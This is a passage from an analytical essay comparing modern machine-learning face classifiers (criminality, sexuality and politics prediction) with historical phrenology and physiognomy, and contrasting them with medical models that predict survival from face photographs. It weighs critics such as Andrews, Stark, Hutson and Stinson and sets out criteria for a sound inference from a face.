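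This argument shows that no prediction is free of assumptions, but some of the assumptions could be minimal. For example, the assumption that tomorrow's photographs will resemble today's involves no biology or psychology. Srećković and Boge could accept this argument and still maintain that machine learning needs much less theory than older methods.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Andrews also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Roughly, they show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases, on average, if every possible world counts equally.

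Suppose Monday and Tuesday were sunny, and two methods have to forecast Wednesday and Thursday. "Same again" forecasts sun on both days, and "opposite" forecasts rain on both. There are four ways the week could continue:

| Wednesday and Thursday | Correct forecasts, "same again" | Correct forecasts, "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, sun | 2 | 0 |
| Sun, rain | 1 | 1 |
| Rain, sun | 1 | 1 |
| Rain, rain | 0 | 2 |
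| Average | 1 | 1 |

On average, each method gets half its forecasts right, which is no better than tossing a coin. A cleverer method or a longer record would not help, because for every world in which a method gets an unseen day right, there is another with the same past in which it gets that day wrong.

The tie disappears if some outcomes are more likely than others. Suppose two more days of sun have a 40 per cent chance, two days of rain have a 10 per cent chance, and each mixed outcome has a 25 per cent chance. Then "same again" averages 1.3 correct forecasts and "opposite" only 0.7. But a forecaster would have to know something about the weather to choose those percentages, because the sunshine on Monday and Tuesday fits all four outcomes.

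The theorems do not prove that all methods are equally good in practice, since there is no reason to think that every conceivable world is equally likely. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, by Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald (2022), argues that they also do not prove that learning algorithms lack justification, because that conclusion treats algorithms as working from data alone. Many standard algorithms also need someone to supply a model, which represents a bias towards some patterns over others. An algorithm is justified relative to that model if it performs as well as the model allows.

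The theorems also do not specify where the necessary assumption comes from. An engineer who assumes only that similar pictures usually have the same label will beat chance wherever that is true, without knowing anything about faces. Andrews and colleagues nevertheless take the theorems to show that learning requires "powerful assumptions about the nature of what is being studied". The theorems apply equally to a network that detects tumours and one that claims to detect criminals, so they cannot be used to tell which is pseudoscience.

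### Protein shapes and maps of cells

Andrews uses two examples from biology to show what difference theory makes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids in its chain. At every stage, its developers used what biologists already knew. They gave it related sequences from other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together may touch in the folded protein, even if far apart on the chain. They built the network around these relationships, and in training they penalised shapes that violated the known geometry of chemical bonds. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold 2's predictions came close to structures that biologists had worked out by experiment.

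The other example is a popular way of plotting gene activity in single cells. Researchers may start with measurements of thousands of genes per cell, which they reduce to a few dozen numbers with one standard method and then to two with another, usually t-SNE or UMAP. They plot each cell as a point on a coloured map and often interpret clusters of points as meaningful groups of cells.

Such a map has to distort some distances. No four points on a flat sheet can all be the same distance apart, so a map of four equally different cells must show some pairs as more alike than others. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested UMAP on a known shape. The resulting map made the shape unrecognisable and introduced groupings that did not exist. People also still chose the method and decided what the clusters meant, although supporters had recommended such maps as free of human bias.

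Chari and Pachter sensibly recommend deciding in advance which features of the data a map should preserve. But the two examples differ in more than their use of theory. AlphaFold's developers could check their predictions against known structures, while researchers exploring unfamiliar cells usually have no correct answer to compare with. A fairer test would compare two networks on the same task, one with biological knowledge built in and one without.

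If all machine learning depends on theory, the misleading maps do too, so dependence on theory cannot explain why AlphaFold succeeded. A more defensible explanation is that AlphaFold's developers stated their assumptions and tested the results, while many users of the maps did neither.

### Building a model and using one

In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (2024), Termine, Ratti and Facchini argued that neither "theory-free" nor "inevitably theory-laden" adequately describes machine learning. In a 2025 revision, Termine and colleagues argue more firmly against the view that theory is inevitable. By "theory" they mean the knowledge, assumptions and vocabulary of the field in which scientists apply a model, such as neurology, and exclude general statistics. They accept that scientists need this knowledge to use a model, but argue that engineers can mostly build one without it.

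Machine learning differs from a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered or died. The model's equations describe how people move between these groups, and writing them requires knowing how infection works.

Then they imagine an engineer who has trained a network called Netty to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. To detect arthritis instead, the engineer can retrain Netty on labelled knee scans in a similar format and adjust a few settings if accuracy falls, without learning anything about knees. Older systems needed someone who knew to measure the thickness of the brain's outer layer, but networks like Netty extract their own features from the pixels. Wang and Kosinski similarly reused a face-recognition network to predict sexual orientation.

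Termine and colleagues concede that data contain theory, since biologists organise databases using their own concepts. They call this "theory-infection", meaning that the model inherits those concepts even though the engineer never has to use them. They also agree that AlphaFold incorporates a lot of biology, but reply that this shows only that theory can help.

Much of the disagreement is about where model building begins. Termine and colleagues don't count collecting and curating data as part of it, partly because other specialists usually do that work. Netty's engineer doesn't need to know about knees, but only because someone who does has already labelled the scans. Andrews counts that person's work as part of the inference. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether theory was necessary even if they agreed on every fact about Netty.

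Termine and colleagues' claim that models can perform well without theory has a more important limit, given in a footnote in the 2025 revision. The claim is about accuracy on new data with the same underlying distribution as the training data. Someone has to know about another hospital's scanners and patients to judge whether its scans meet that condition.

Two case studies from biology cannot settle whether engineers ought to use more knowledge of the field. Some researchers expect such knowledge to make models more reliable when conditions change, but the success of general-purpose models suggests that it may not be needed. Answering the question will partly require experiments.

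### The content of a correlation

The biologist Richard Lewontin criticised the idea of theory-free statistics decades before these debates. Andrews and colleagues quote his argument that correlation as a method has no real-world content, so any statement about the world "must come from the content imported into the analysis".

The table of five invented men illustrates his point. The correlation between their forearm lengths and heights is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if someone relabelled the columns "rainfall" and "umbrellas sold". The arithmetic is the same for any subject, so engineers can easily apply a method developed for brains to knees. Pearson had to add the idea of heredity himself when he interpreted correlations between brothers.

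Researchers cannot avoid bringing outside knowledge to their data, and doing so is often harmless. For example, whoever measured the five men knows that one column contains heights. The problem comes when researchers bring in a doubtful idea, such as inborn criminality, and then present it as a finding from the data.

### Where assumptions enter a face classifier

Wu and Zhang claimed that their classifier was free of human observers' biases. Their study nevertheless required an assumption at each stage:

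| Choice | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Ask whether faces reveal criminality | Criminality is a lasting property of a person that could show in a still photograph |
| Label convicted and wanted men "criminal" | Police and courts have identified the right people |
| Label men from the web "non-criminal" | None of them, or very few, has committed a crime |
| Crop the pictures, remove colour and even out brightness | What remains reflects the man more than the circumstances of the photograph |
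| Use a convolutional network | Patterns among neighbouring pixels are informative |
| Report overall accuracy | Wrongly accusing a man counts the same as missing a criminal |
| Test on held-out pictures from the same collection | Future pictures will resemble these |
| Call the result "inference on criminality" | The difference lies in the men's characters |

Only the choice of network clearly counts as building a model without theory. Termine and colleagues could accept that most of the other assumptions belong to the data or to the model's use.

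The last assumption matters most. All the "criminal" photographs came from official sources and all the others from the web, so Wu and Zhang could have labelled the two groups "official photograph" and "web photograph" without moving any image between them. The network would have been just as accurate, but the paper would have reported a way to tell official photographs from web photographs.

Andrews and colleagues describe the general problem as separating regularities in the world from those that researchers create when they collect and label data. They go too far in claiming that a model trained on such data always predicts the labeller's judgement, since a model trained on death records predicts deaths, though the claim does fit Wu and Zhang's label "criminal".

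The legal scholar Jake Goldenfein (2019), in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, considers what happens when people accept such results as knowledge. He uses "computational empiricism" to mean treating computation as a way to discover truths about people that no human observer could perceive. Wu and Zhang, like Galton, found no criminal type in their average faces, but they took the network's success as evidence of a difference that only a computer could measure.

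Goldenfein argues that physiognomic experiments continue partly because physiognomy has no accepted theory, which leaves researchers free to report correlations that are "unpinned from theoretical accountability". Gall's critics could test his claim that the skull follows the shape of the brain, but critics of an unexplained correlation have no such claim to test and have to search the data for confounders.

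Goldenfein also doubts that accuracy will determine whether institutions accept these systems. But it sometimes does, as when HireVue dropped its facial analysis after finding that it added little. A pattern that people cannot see may be real, but if nobody can tell what a network has detected, it is harder to notice when the pattern comes from the camera rather than the face.

### A user who wants only prediction

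Andrews and colleagues argue that "acting on model outputs is *de facto* causal interpretation", which would apply even to an employer who wants to know who will steal and does not care why. They give the example of a bank whose algorithm recommends refusing loans to Black applicants more often. If the bank follows the recommendation, it behaves as if something about the applicants made them less likely to repay, when the cause might be the bank's own past refusals or the interest rates it charged.

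The bank may well be making this mistake, but the general claim is too strong. Someone who sees the neighbours carrying umbrellas and takes one too acts on a correlation without believing that umbrellas cause rain. This works because the neighbours' umbrellas indicate rain whatever the observer does.

In the invented firm, by contrast, a furrowed brow predicts dismissal for theft among present workers because it indicates who works in the yard. Applicants do not yet work in the yard or the office. If the owner assigns them without regard to their faces, a furrow will not predict where they will work, and so will not predict whether they will steal. His prediction therefore fails when he uses it for hiring, even though he never claimed to know what furrows meant.

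The owner could find this out without a theory of faces by recording a prediction for each applicant, hiring people without looking at it, and comparing the predictions with what happened a year later. Researchers checked parole tables in a similar way, by applying them to prisoners released later. The owner would still have to decide what counted as theft and make sure the guards searched everyone equally. Even a successful trial would be a guide to future applicants only while the jobs, the guards and the people applying stayed much the same.

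## Where the historical comparison holds and where it fails

People who call face classifiers "phrenology" may mean that the classifiers rest on the same reasoning as the old work, win support in the same way, or do the same harm. One of these could be true of a classifier without the others.

### The claim that the reasoning is the same

Andrews and colleagues write that inferring behaviour, illness, inner states or life outcomes from images repeats the "essential inferential logic" of physiognomy, and that machine learning does not make the inference more secure. They say a physiognomist notices that a feature and a trait occur together and assumes that a common biological cause produces both. They object that many causes could make a classifier accurate, and that researchers tend to choose a biological one without ruling out the others.

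Andrews and colleagues give the example of a network that Kabir and colleagues trained to sort faces into normal, drug-addicted, autistic and criminal, with a reported accuracy of 89.5 per cent. Kabir's team said only that they had collected the pictures with a "web gathering technique", which Andrews and colleagues think probably meant typing the category names into a search engine. Every sample face in the autism category belonged to someone with a chromosomal disorder, and a search for autistic people mostly returns pictures of people with Down syndrome or similar conditions. Autism has no known facial signs. The network had probably learned to recognise chromosomal disorders and label them as autism, much as Gall found a bump on convicted thieves and called it an organ of theft.

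Andrews and colleagues also argue that a biological explanation needs biological evidence of a mechanism. For the laboratory study of faces and politics, they recommend using a bite bar to hold the jaw still, but add that even this would leave most confounders in place. Requiring biological evidence is fair for anyone who says that hormones or genes link faces to politics, but stricter than necessary for someone who claims only to predict politics from a face. If the correlation stayed at 0.22 with every jaw held still, head tilt could no longer explain it, whatever the true cause was.

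Stark and Hutson make the broader claim that physiognomic logic is "intrinsic" to computer vision whenever people apply it to humans, and that technical improvements cannot remove it. They define physiognomic AI as the use of software to infer or rank people's "body composition, protected class status, perceived character, capabilities, and future social outcomes" from their physical or behavioural characteristics. In their view, computer vision estimates what a picture does not show, such as depth, from what it does show, and physiognomists also infer the hidden from the visible. They extend the claim even to software that only detects faces, arguing that it determines who has a face and that a person whose face it misses suffers an indignity.

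Inferring hidden traits from visible ones cannot explain why phrenology failed, because doctors make the same kind of inference when they see yellow eyes and suspect liver disease. Even Lichtenberg, a sharp critic of physiognomy, wrote that science often requires inferring "from the visible to the invisible".

Stark and Hutson expected this objection. They accept that they group seemingly benign technologies with harmful ones, but reply that many common practices do rely on physiognomic principles. They also suggest a continuum from implicit to explicit physiognomy, with face detection at the implicit end and facial analysis software often nearer the explicit end. The continuum is more useful than the definition, but a regulator would still need another test to decide where a system belongs on it.

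They also argue that judgements from faces cannot be turned into general rules and then applied to individuals. They cite the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. For example, if districts with more immigrants have higher literacy, it does not follow that immigrants read better than their neighbours, because the immigrants may have moved to districts with good schools. Wang and Kosinski did not make this mistake, since they had a photograph and a stated orientation for each person. Doctors and insurers apply group rates to individuals all the time, and they go wrong when they treat a probability as a certainty.

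### Five parallels with phrenology

Stark and Hutson also compare the two fields as institutions, using five features of phrenology described by the legal scholar Pierre Schlag. The most telling is reification, which here means treating a description of behaviour as a thing that causes it. Phrenologists called a man destructive because of what he had done, then explained what he had done by his organ of destructiveness. Wu and Zhang similarly used "criminal" to label men with a police or court record, then treated criminality as something a classifier could infer from a face.

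Another parallel is the appeal to common belief. Lavater argued from the fact that everyone judges faces. Wang and Kosinski supported their case by saying that people can accurately judge others' character from their faces, but conceded that such judgements are "not very accurate". Presumably they meant that people do slightly better than chance, which is much weaker support.

The remaining parallels are with how phrenologists built an intricate system around faculties that did not exist, looked for evidence to confirm it, and advertised its usefulness. In 1882 the phrenologist Nelson Sizer remarked that people had once asked whether phrenology was true and now asked whether it benefited mankind. As modern counterparts, Stark and Hutson cite a rise of more than 300 per cent in peer-reviewed AI papers between 1998 and 2018, and technology companies' promotion of AI for "social good".

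These are weak grounds for rejecting a method. The count of papers covers all of AI, and vaccine makers also advertise their usefulness. Schlag made his list to compare phrenology with American legal thought, so it may describe how academic fields sustain themselves rather than what was wrong with phrenology. The charge of avoiding contrary evidence doesn't fit everyone either. After critics blamed make-up, beards and camera angles for the dating-site results, Kosinski's team ran a study that controlled for most of these and published a modest correlation. Gall made no comparable change to his system after the 1790s.

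Sublime is concerned that machine learning gives discredited ideas "a new veneer of legitimacy" through high scores, and this concern does depend on the technology. Hashemi and Hall's score of 97 per cent, for example, looked like a precise answer to a question about criminals, but the cameras alone could have produced it.

### Stinson's objection to the label

The philosopher Catherine Stinson thinks the new research is bad but doubts that calling it phrenology explains why. She thinks critics who use the label without explaining what is at stake are unlikely to persuade scientists. Her essay appeared in the magazine *Aeon* in 2020 and on The Next Web in 2021 as *What facial recognition and the racist pseudoscience of phrenology have in common*. The summary above Bunk's excerpt, *Algorithms Associating Appearance and Criminality Have a Dark Past*, overstates her objection by calling phrenology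 analogies "a dead-end". The essay itself uses "dead-end project" to describe physiognomy.

Stinson asks whether critics mean that the methods do not work or that using them would be wrong even if they did. We cannot tell from the history of phrenology, because the objections to it have changed. In the nineteenth century, many opponents thought it heretical to place mental functions in different parts of the brain, since this threatened the unity of the soul. Few saw a serious moral problem in judging someone's intellect by the shape of their head. The most influential scientific objection came from the French physician Jean Pierre Flourens, who damaged the brains of rabbits and pigeons and concluded that mental functions are spread throughout the brain. Neuroscientists now accept instead that particular brain circuits serve particular functions, so phrenology lost credibility partly for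 reasons that few people would still give.

Stinson objects to Wu and Zhang's work on both scientific and moral grounds. Like other critics, she notes that a suspect's looks and heavy policing affect who gets convicted, and she adds that unequal access to lawyers does too. A classifier would wrongly flag people who resemble past convicts, many of them from groups that the police already watch too closely. Wu and Zhang opposed using their method in law enforcement, but Stinson points out that they gave only statistical reasons.

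Stinson then compares physiognomy with cold fusion, the discredited idea of nuclear fusion at around room temperature. Scientists who keep looking for cold fusion mostly waste their own time, but reviving physiognomy can hurt other people. She argues that curiosity is a poor excuse for reviving a project invented to support colonial and class structures.

Stinson separates error from harm, which makes it easier to explain how an accurate classifier could be harmful. Andrews and colleagues find this case harder because they trace the harm mainly to mistakes, on the principle that wrong theories lead to wrong interventions. But they also report that, as of 2024, 63 countries outlawed homosexuality and 11 of them punished it with death. In those countries, a classifier that identified gay people perfectly could be more dangerous than one that did not work.

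Stinson is less convincing when she says that faces and criminality aren't linked, because if they were, the many people who looked for links "wouldn't have come up dry". Past failure is good evidence against a large effect, particularly after Goring's study of 3,000 convicts, but weaker evidence against a small one. A study needs about 160 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22, the figure for faces and politics. Cleeton and Knight had about 30 when they tested character analysis in 1924.

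She also writes that Wu and Zhang's search for criminal features "borrows directly" from Galton's composite portraits. They did compute average faces, but their main result came from classifiers, which use whatever features separate two groups rather than those one group has in common.

### Whether a bad ancestry counts against a method

A method's origin does not determine whether it works. Galton and Pearson developed correlation while trying to prove that ability and vice run in families, and critics of face classifiers now use it to expose confounders. Galton also promoted fingerprinting. According to Stark and Hutson, he hoped that fingerprints would reveal racial differences and was disappointed to find none. Fingerprints still work well for identifying people.

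Knowing the history can still help people see where to look for mistakes. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Hashemi and Hall named Lombroso as the motivation for their work, though this does not show that their network failed. But Bowyer and colleagues also say that Lombroso's research lost its standing because he had no valid control groups, and a reader who knew that would have asked at once where Hashemi and Hall's "non-criminal" photographs came from.

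A record of failure also justifies asking for stronger evidence. If ten people have claimed to turn lead into gold and all ten were mistaken or lying, it makes sense to examine the eleventh more carefully, but he should still get a hearing if he brings a new kind of test.

The original purpose of a method matters less than Stinson suggests, partly because the purposes varied. Stark and Hutson note that many phrenologists considered their science a tool of liberal reform that would help separate incorrigible offenders from those who had merely gone astray, but these good intentions did not make the sorting accurate. How officials used such judgements is a better guide to the risks than what the inventors wanted. Courts and institutions confined and sterilised people based on labels that nobody had properly checked, which is a reason to keep officials from using untested labels, whether they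 come from a face, a family tree or a questionnaire.

### The inference step by step

How closely the new work resembles the old depends on which part of the inference one compares.

| Step | From Lavater to Sheldon | Face classifiers since 2016 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Convictions, reputations, opinions of guards and teachers | Convictions and arrests, but also people's own accounts of their sexuality, politics or personality | **Partly alike.** Studies of criminality kept the old label, but self-descriptions do not depend on how a stranger sees the face |
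| Measurements | Impressions, calipers, lists of anomalies that could grow | Hundreds or thousands of numbers from a fixed procedure | **Different.** The procedure is consistent, but few of the numbers have a meaning that anyone can name |
| Samples | Prisoners against soldiers, students or firemen | Police pictures against web pictures, or, in better studies, everyone from one website or laboratory | **Partly alike.** The worst studies repeat Lombroso's mistake, and the best avoid much of it |
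| Tests on new cases | Rare. Goring's results came 37 years after Lombroso's first edition | Routine on held-out pictures, less common on pictures from elsewhere | **Different.** Researchers can now catch an accidental pattern before they publish |
| Causal story | Organs of the mind, atavism, bad heredity | Hormones, genes, upbringing, other people's reactions, or none | **Partly alike.** Researchers still propose biological causes they have not tested, but seldom insist on one |
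| Use on individuals | Sentencing and hiring | Hiring and security software, though several researchers oppose such uses | **Alike.** A difference between groups becomes a judgement about one person |

The greatest improvement is held-out testing, which checks a pattern on data that were not used to find it. Suppose a phrenologist compares 40 bumps in thieves and honest people, none of them related to theft. He takes a bump seriously if chance would produce so large a difference only one time in 20. If the bumps vary independently, he has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. If he then checks that bump on new heads, it has only a one in 20 chance of passing again. Wu and Zhang took this second step, which Gall did not, but it could not rule out the possibility that their result came from differences between their two sources of photographs.

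Defenders can also argue, as Wang and Kosinski do, that people's poor judgement of faces does not prove that the signs are absent, since people may be unable to detect or interpret them. They are right, and the psychologists who discredited Blackford's rules did not rule out patterns that nobody had thought to measure. But hidden signals are harder to check than the jug ears a doctor could look for on Lombroso's prisoners, because nobody can tell by looking at the 4,096 numbers that represent a face whether they reflect the camera angle. A claim about a hidden signal therefore needs stricter control over the photographs than a claim about ears.

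Some of the new predictions probably rest on weak but real associations with glasses, make-up and pose rather than the shape of the face. This only partly separates them from physiognomy. Stark and Hutson cite the historian Sharrona Pearl, who found that nineteenth-century physiognomists also judged clothing, gesture and decoration.

Modern researchers have also distanced themselves from the old theories. Goring, Hooton and Sheldon all recommended controlling who has children. Neither Wang and Kosinski nor Wu and Zhang propose this, which is a large moral difference. The modern researchers have broken less completely with the idea of inborn character. Kosinski's team still lists genes among the possible links between faces and politics, and Stinson quotes Wu and Zhang as replying that being a criminal requires "a host of abnormal (outlier) personal traits".

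The new systems are more dangerous in one way, because many employers can use the same program. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in 20. If they judge independently, all three will reject only one good applicant in 8,000. If they use the same program, they will all reject the same one in 20. But software is easier to examine than an interviewer. Blackford's interviewers wrote their verdicts in cipher, whereas the reporters who tested Retorio's hiring program could change a headscarf or a bookshelf and compare the scores.

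### Predicting death from a photograph

Andrews and colleagues list "clinical conditions" among the things people should not expect to infer from images by this logic. Medicine is a hard case for their argument, because illness does change faces. Blood loss makes the skin pale, a lack of oxygen can turn the lips blue, and some kidney diseases make the face swell. Exhaustion makes the eyelids droop, and severe weight loss hollows the temples. Doctors still use the name "Hippocratic face" for the sunken eyes and sharp nose that ancient Greek physicians noticed in dying patients. Galen and Lichtenberg wanted to know what connected a sign with the thing it signified. Here the connection is that disease acts on the blood, fluid, fat and muscle under the skin.

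Doctors already consider patients' appearance but have no standard way to assess it. *FaceAge*, from the Harvard-affiliated research programme AIM, describes an attempt to provide one. Researchers trained a network to estimate age from the faces of 58,851 healthy people, then applied it to 6,196 cancer patients. On average the patients looked older than they were, and those who looked older tended to die sooner.

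The same group then built FAHR-Face, which Haugg, Lee and colleagues described in a 2025 preprint, *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the work in October 2026. The group took more than 40 million unlabelled face pictures, hid parts of each one and trained a network to fill in the gaps. This taught the network how faces usually look without giving it any health information. They then trained one version to estimate age and another to predict survival, using photographs of 34,389 patients who had received radiotherapy, nearly all of them for cancer.

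The researchers compared the survival model's predictions with how long patients lived. In 3,822 held-out patients from the same hospitals, the model had a C-index of 0.72: in pairs where the records showed which patient had died first, the model had given that patient the higher risk about 72 times in 100. More than half of the patients with scores above 0.9 died within 90 days, compared with 2 per cent of those with scores below 0.1.

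Some of that success came from information the doctors already had. Before any adjustment, the published ratios imply that a patient with a score of 0.7 had about four times the death rate of one with a score of 0.2. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, type of cancer, treatment and year, the ratio fell to about 2.2. When they applied the model to 4,892 patients at a Dutch clinic and adjusted only for age, sex and type of cancer, it was about 1.5. The link was much weaker there, but it did hold in another country, which no study of criminal faces has shown.

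The age model had a similar problem. It overestimated the Dutch patients' ages by an average of 4.7 years. These patients may have been in worse health than the American patients, or the clinic's camera and lighting may have made them look older. Among Dutch patients aged 60 and over, the model's age estimate predicted death within three months with an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for their real age, which the clinic had on file.

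Haugg and colleagues also tested the age model on pairs of pictures of the same person. Make-up, expression, lighting and camera angle made no statistically significant difference to the estimated age, though nose surgery added about a year. The survival model needs the same test, since it uses different parts of the face. The researchers acknowledge that lighting, expression and picture quality can affect accuracy, that their patients came mainly from Western centres, and that only a prospective trial could show whether the models help patients.

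In November 2026 a team at the University of Copenhagen published a study in *Nature Communications* of patients arriving at an emergency department. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *丹麦最新研究：只靠一张面部照片，AI就有望帮患者预测死亡风险* (2026), the researchers trained a model on nearly 28,000 of the photographs that staff at Herlev Hospital sometimes take to avoid mixing patients up. The model predicted death within a day, a week and a month, and the researchers checked its predictions against the dates on which patients died.

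The researchers compared the model with the early warning score that staff already use, which combines breathing rate, heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure and alertness. Morten Scheibye-Knudsen, the senior researcher, said that the model was 34 per cent better at predicting early death. How impressive that is depends on the measure, because catching 67 of every 100 deaths instead of 50 would be a 34 per cent improvement, and so would raising an AUC from 0.65 to 0.87. The warning score also leaves out the patient's age, which a photograph partly reveals. Older patients are more likely to die, so some of the model's advantage may come from detecting their age.

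Among patients whom staff had classed as low-risk, the model identified a group with a more than 13-fold higher risk of death. Their pulse and blood pressure had given little cause for concern, according to Hole (2026) in *Ett bilde avslører risikoen for død*. This result gives some support to the idea that a network can combine signs that are individually too faint for people to notice.

The model relied mainly on the areas around the eyes, nose and mouth, and on skin colour. Illness could plausibly show there, but an oxygen tube also runs under the nose. A map of the areas the model relied on cannot show whether it was responding to a bluish lip or to a tube that a nurse had already fitted. The Danish researchers say they still need to test the model in clinical practice and find out which bodily changes it detects.

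Even a death can depend partly on how people judge a face. Haugg and colleagues suggest that their models could "flag patients unlikely to tolerate aggressive therapy". If doctors withheld treatment from a flagged patient who would have survived it, the patient's death would seem to confirm the prediction. Burgess's parole scores carried a similar risk.

### What separates a sound inference from an unsound one

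Researchers who predict death from photographs follow the same steps as physiognomists, so those steps alone do not make a method unsound. Its soundness depends on how well each step is justified.

A sound inference from a face needs an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the face. A date of death comes close, though treatment can influence it. A conviction is less independent, and a chatbot's verdict on a computer-generated face can't be checked against any outcome. Medical labels can have the same problem. Andrews and colleagues describe an imaginary system that is trained on doctors' past diagnoses and sends a woman home with anxiety pills when she is having a heart attack. Doctors have often missed heart attacks in women, and a model trained on their diagnoses would miss them too. A model trained on later test results or deaths might avoid this mistake.

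The groups being compared should also differ in the outcome, not in how they were photographed. The Danish team's patients all came through one emergency department, and staff photographed them before anyone knew who would die. Wu and Zhang did not have this advantage. Kosinski's laboratory study of politics does well by this standard, so its small correlation deserves more attention than the much higher scores for criminality.

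Researchers then have to test the prediction in a different setting and compare it with what the user could learn more simply. The Dutch results for FAHR-Face showed that the survival model still worked in another country, and that guessing a patient's age from a photograph was hardly more informative than looking up the date of birth. An employer considering the "Photo Big 5" would likewise need to know what it adds to an applicant's work record.

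The claim should also be about something the evidence can test. Illness is a present condition of the body, and a face can change with it. Researchers can photograph the same patient repeatedly, and Harvard's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) reports that patients whose faces seemed to age more slowly during treatment tended to live longer. Lichtenberg had wished for before-and-after evidence of this kind. Lombroso and Sheldon claimed that the traits they described were inborn, but a single photograph cannot show that a trait is even permanent.

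Knowing why a prediction works also helps people recognise when it will fail. A doctor who knows that anaemia makes skin pale will expect the sign to be harder to see in dark skin, and can look inside the eyelid instead. Someone who knows only that a network's score correlates with later pay cannot make that kind of correction.

Even when an inference is sound, whether to act on it depends on what happens to the people it gets wrong. Suppose two in 1,000 of the Danish low-risk patients would normally die within a month. A 13-fold higher risk would be 26 in 1,000, so 974 of every 1,000 flagged patients would survive the month. That risk is a good reason to take another blood sample, which costs little and can show that the alarm was false. The same odds would not justify rejecting a job applicant as dishonest, since no comparable test for honesty exists and the applicant may never learn the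 reason.
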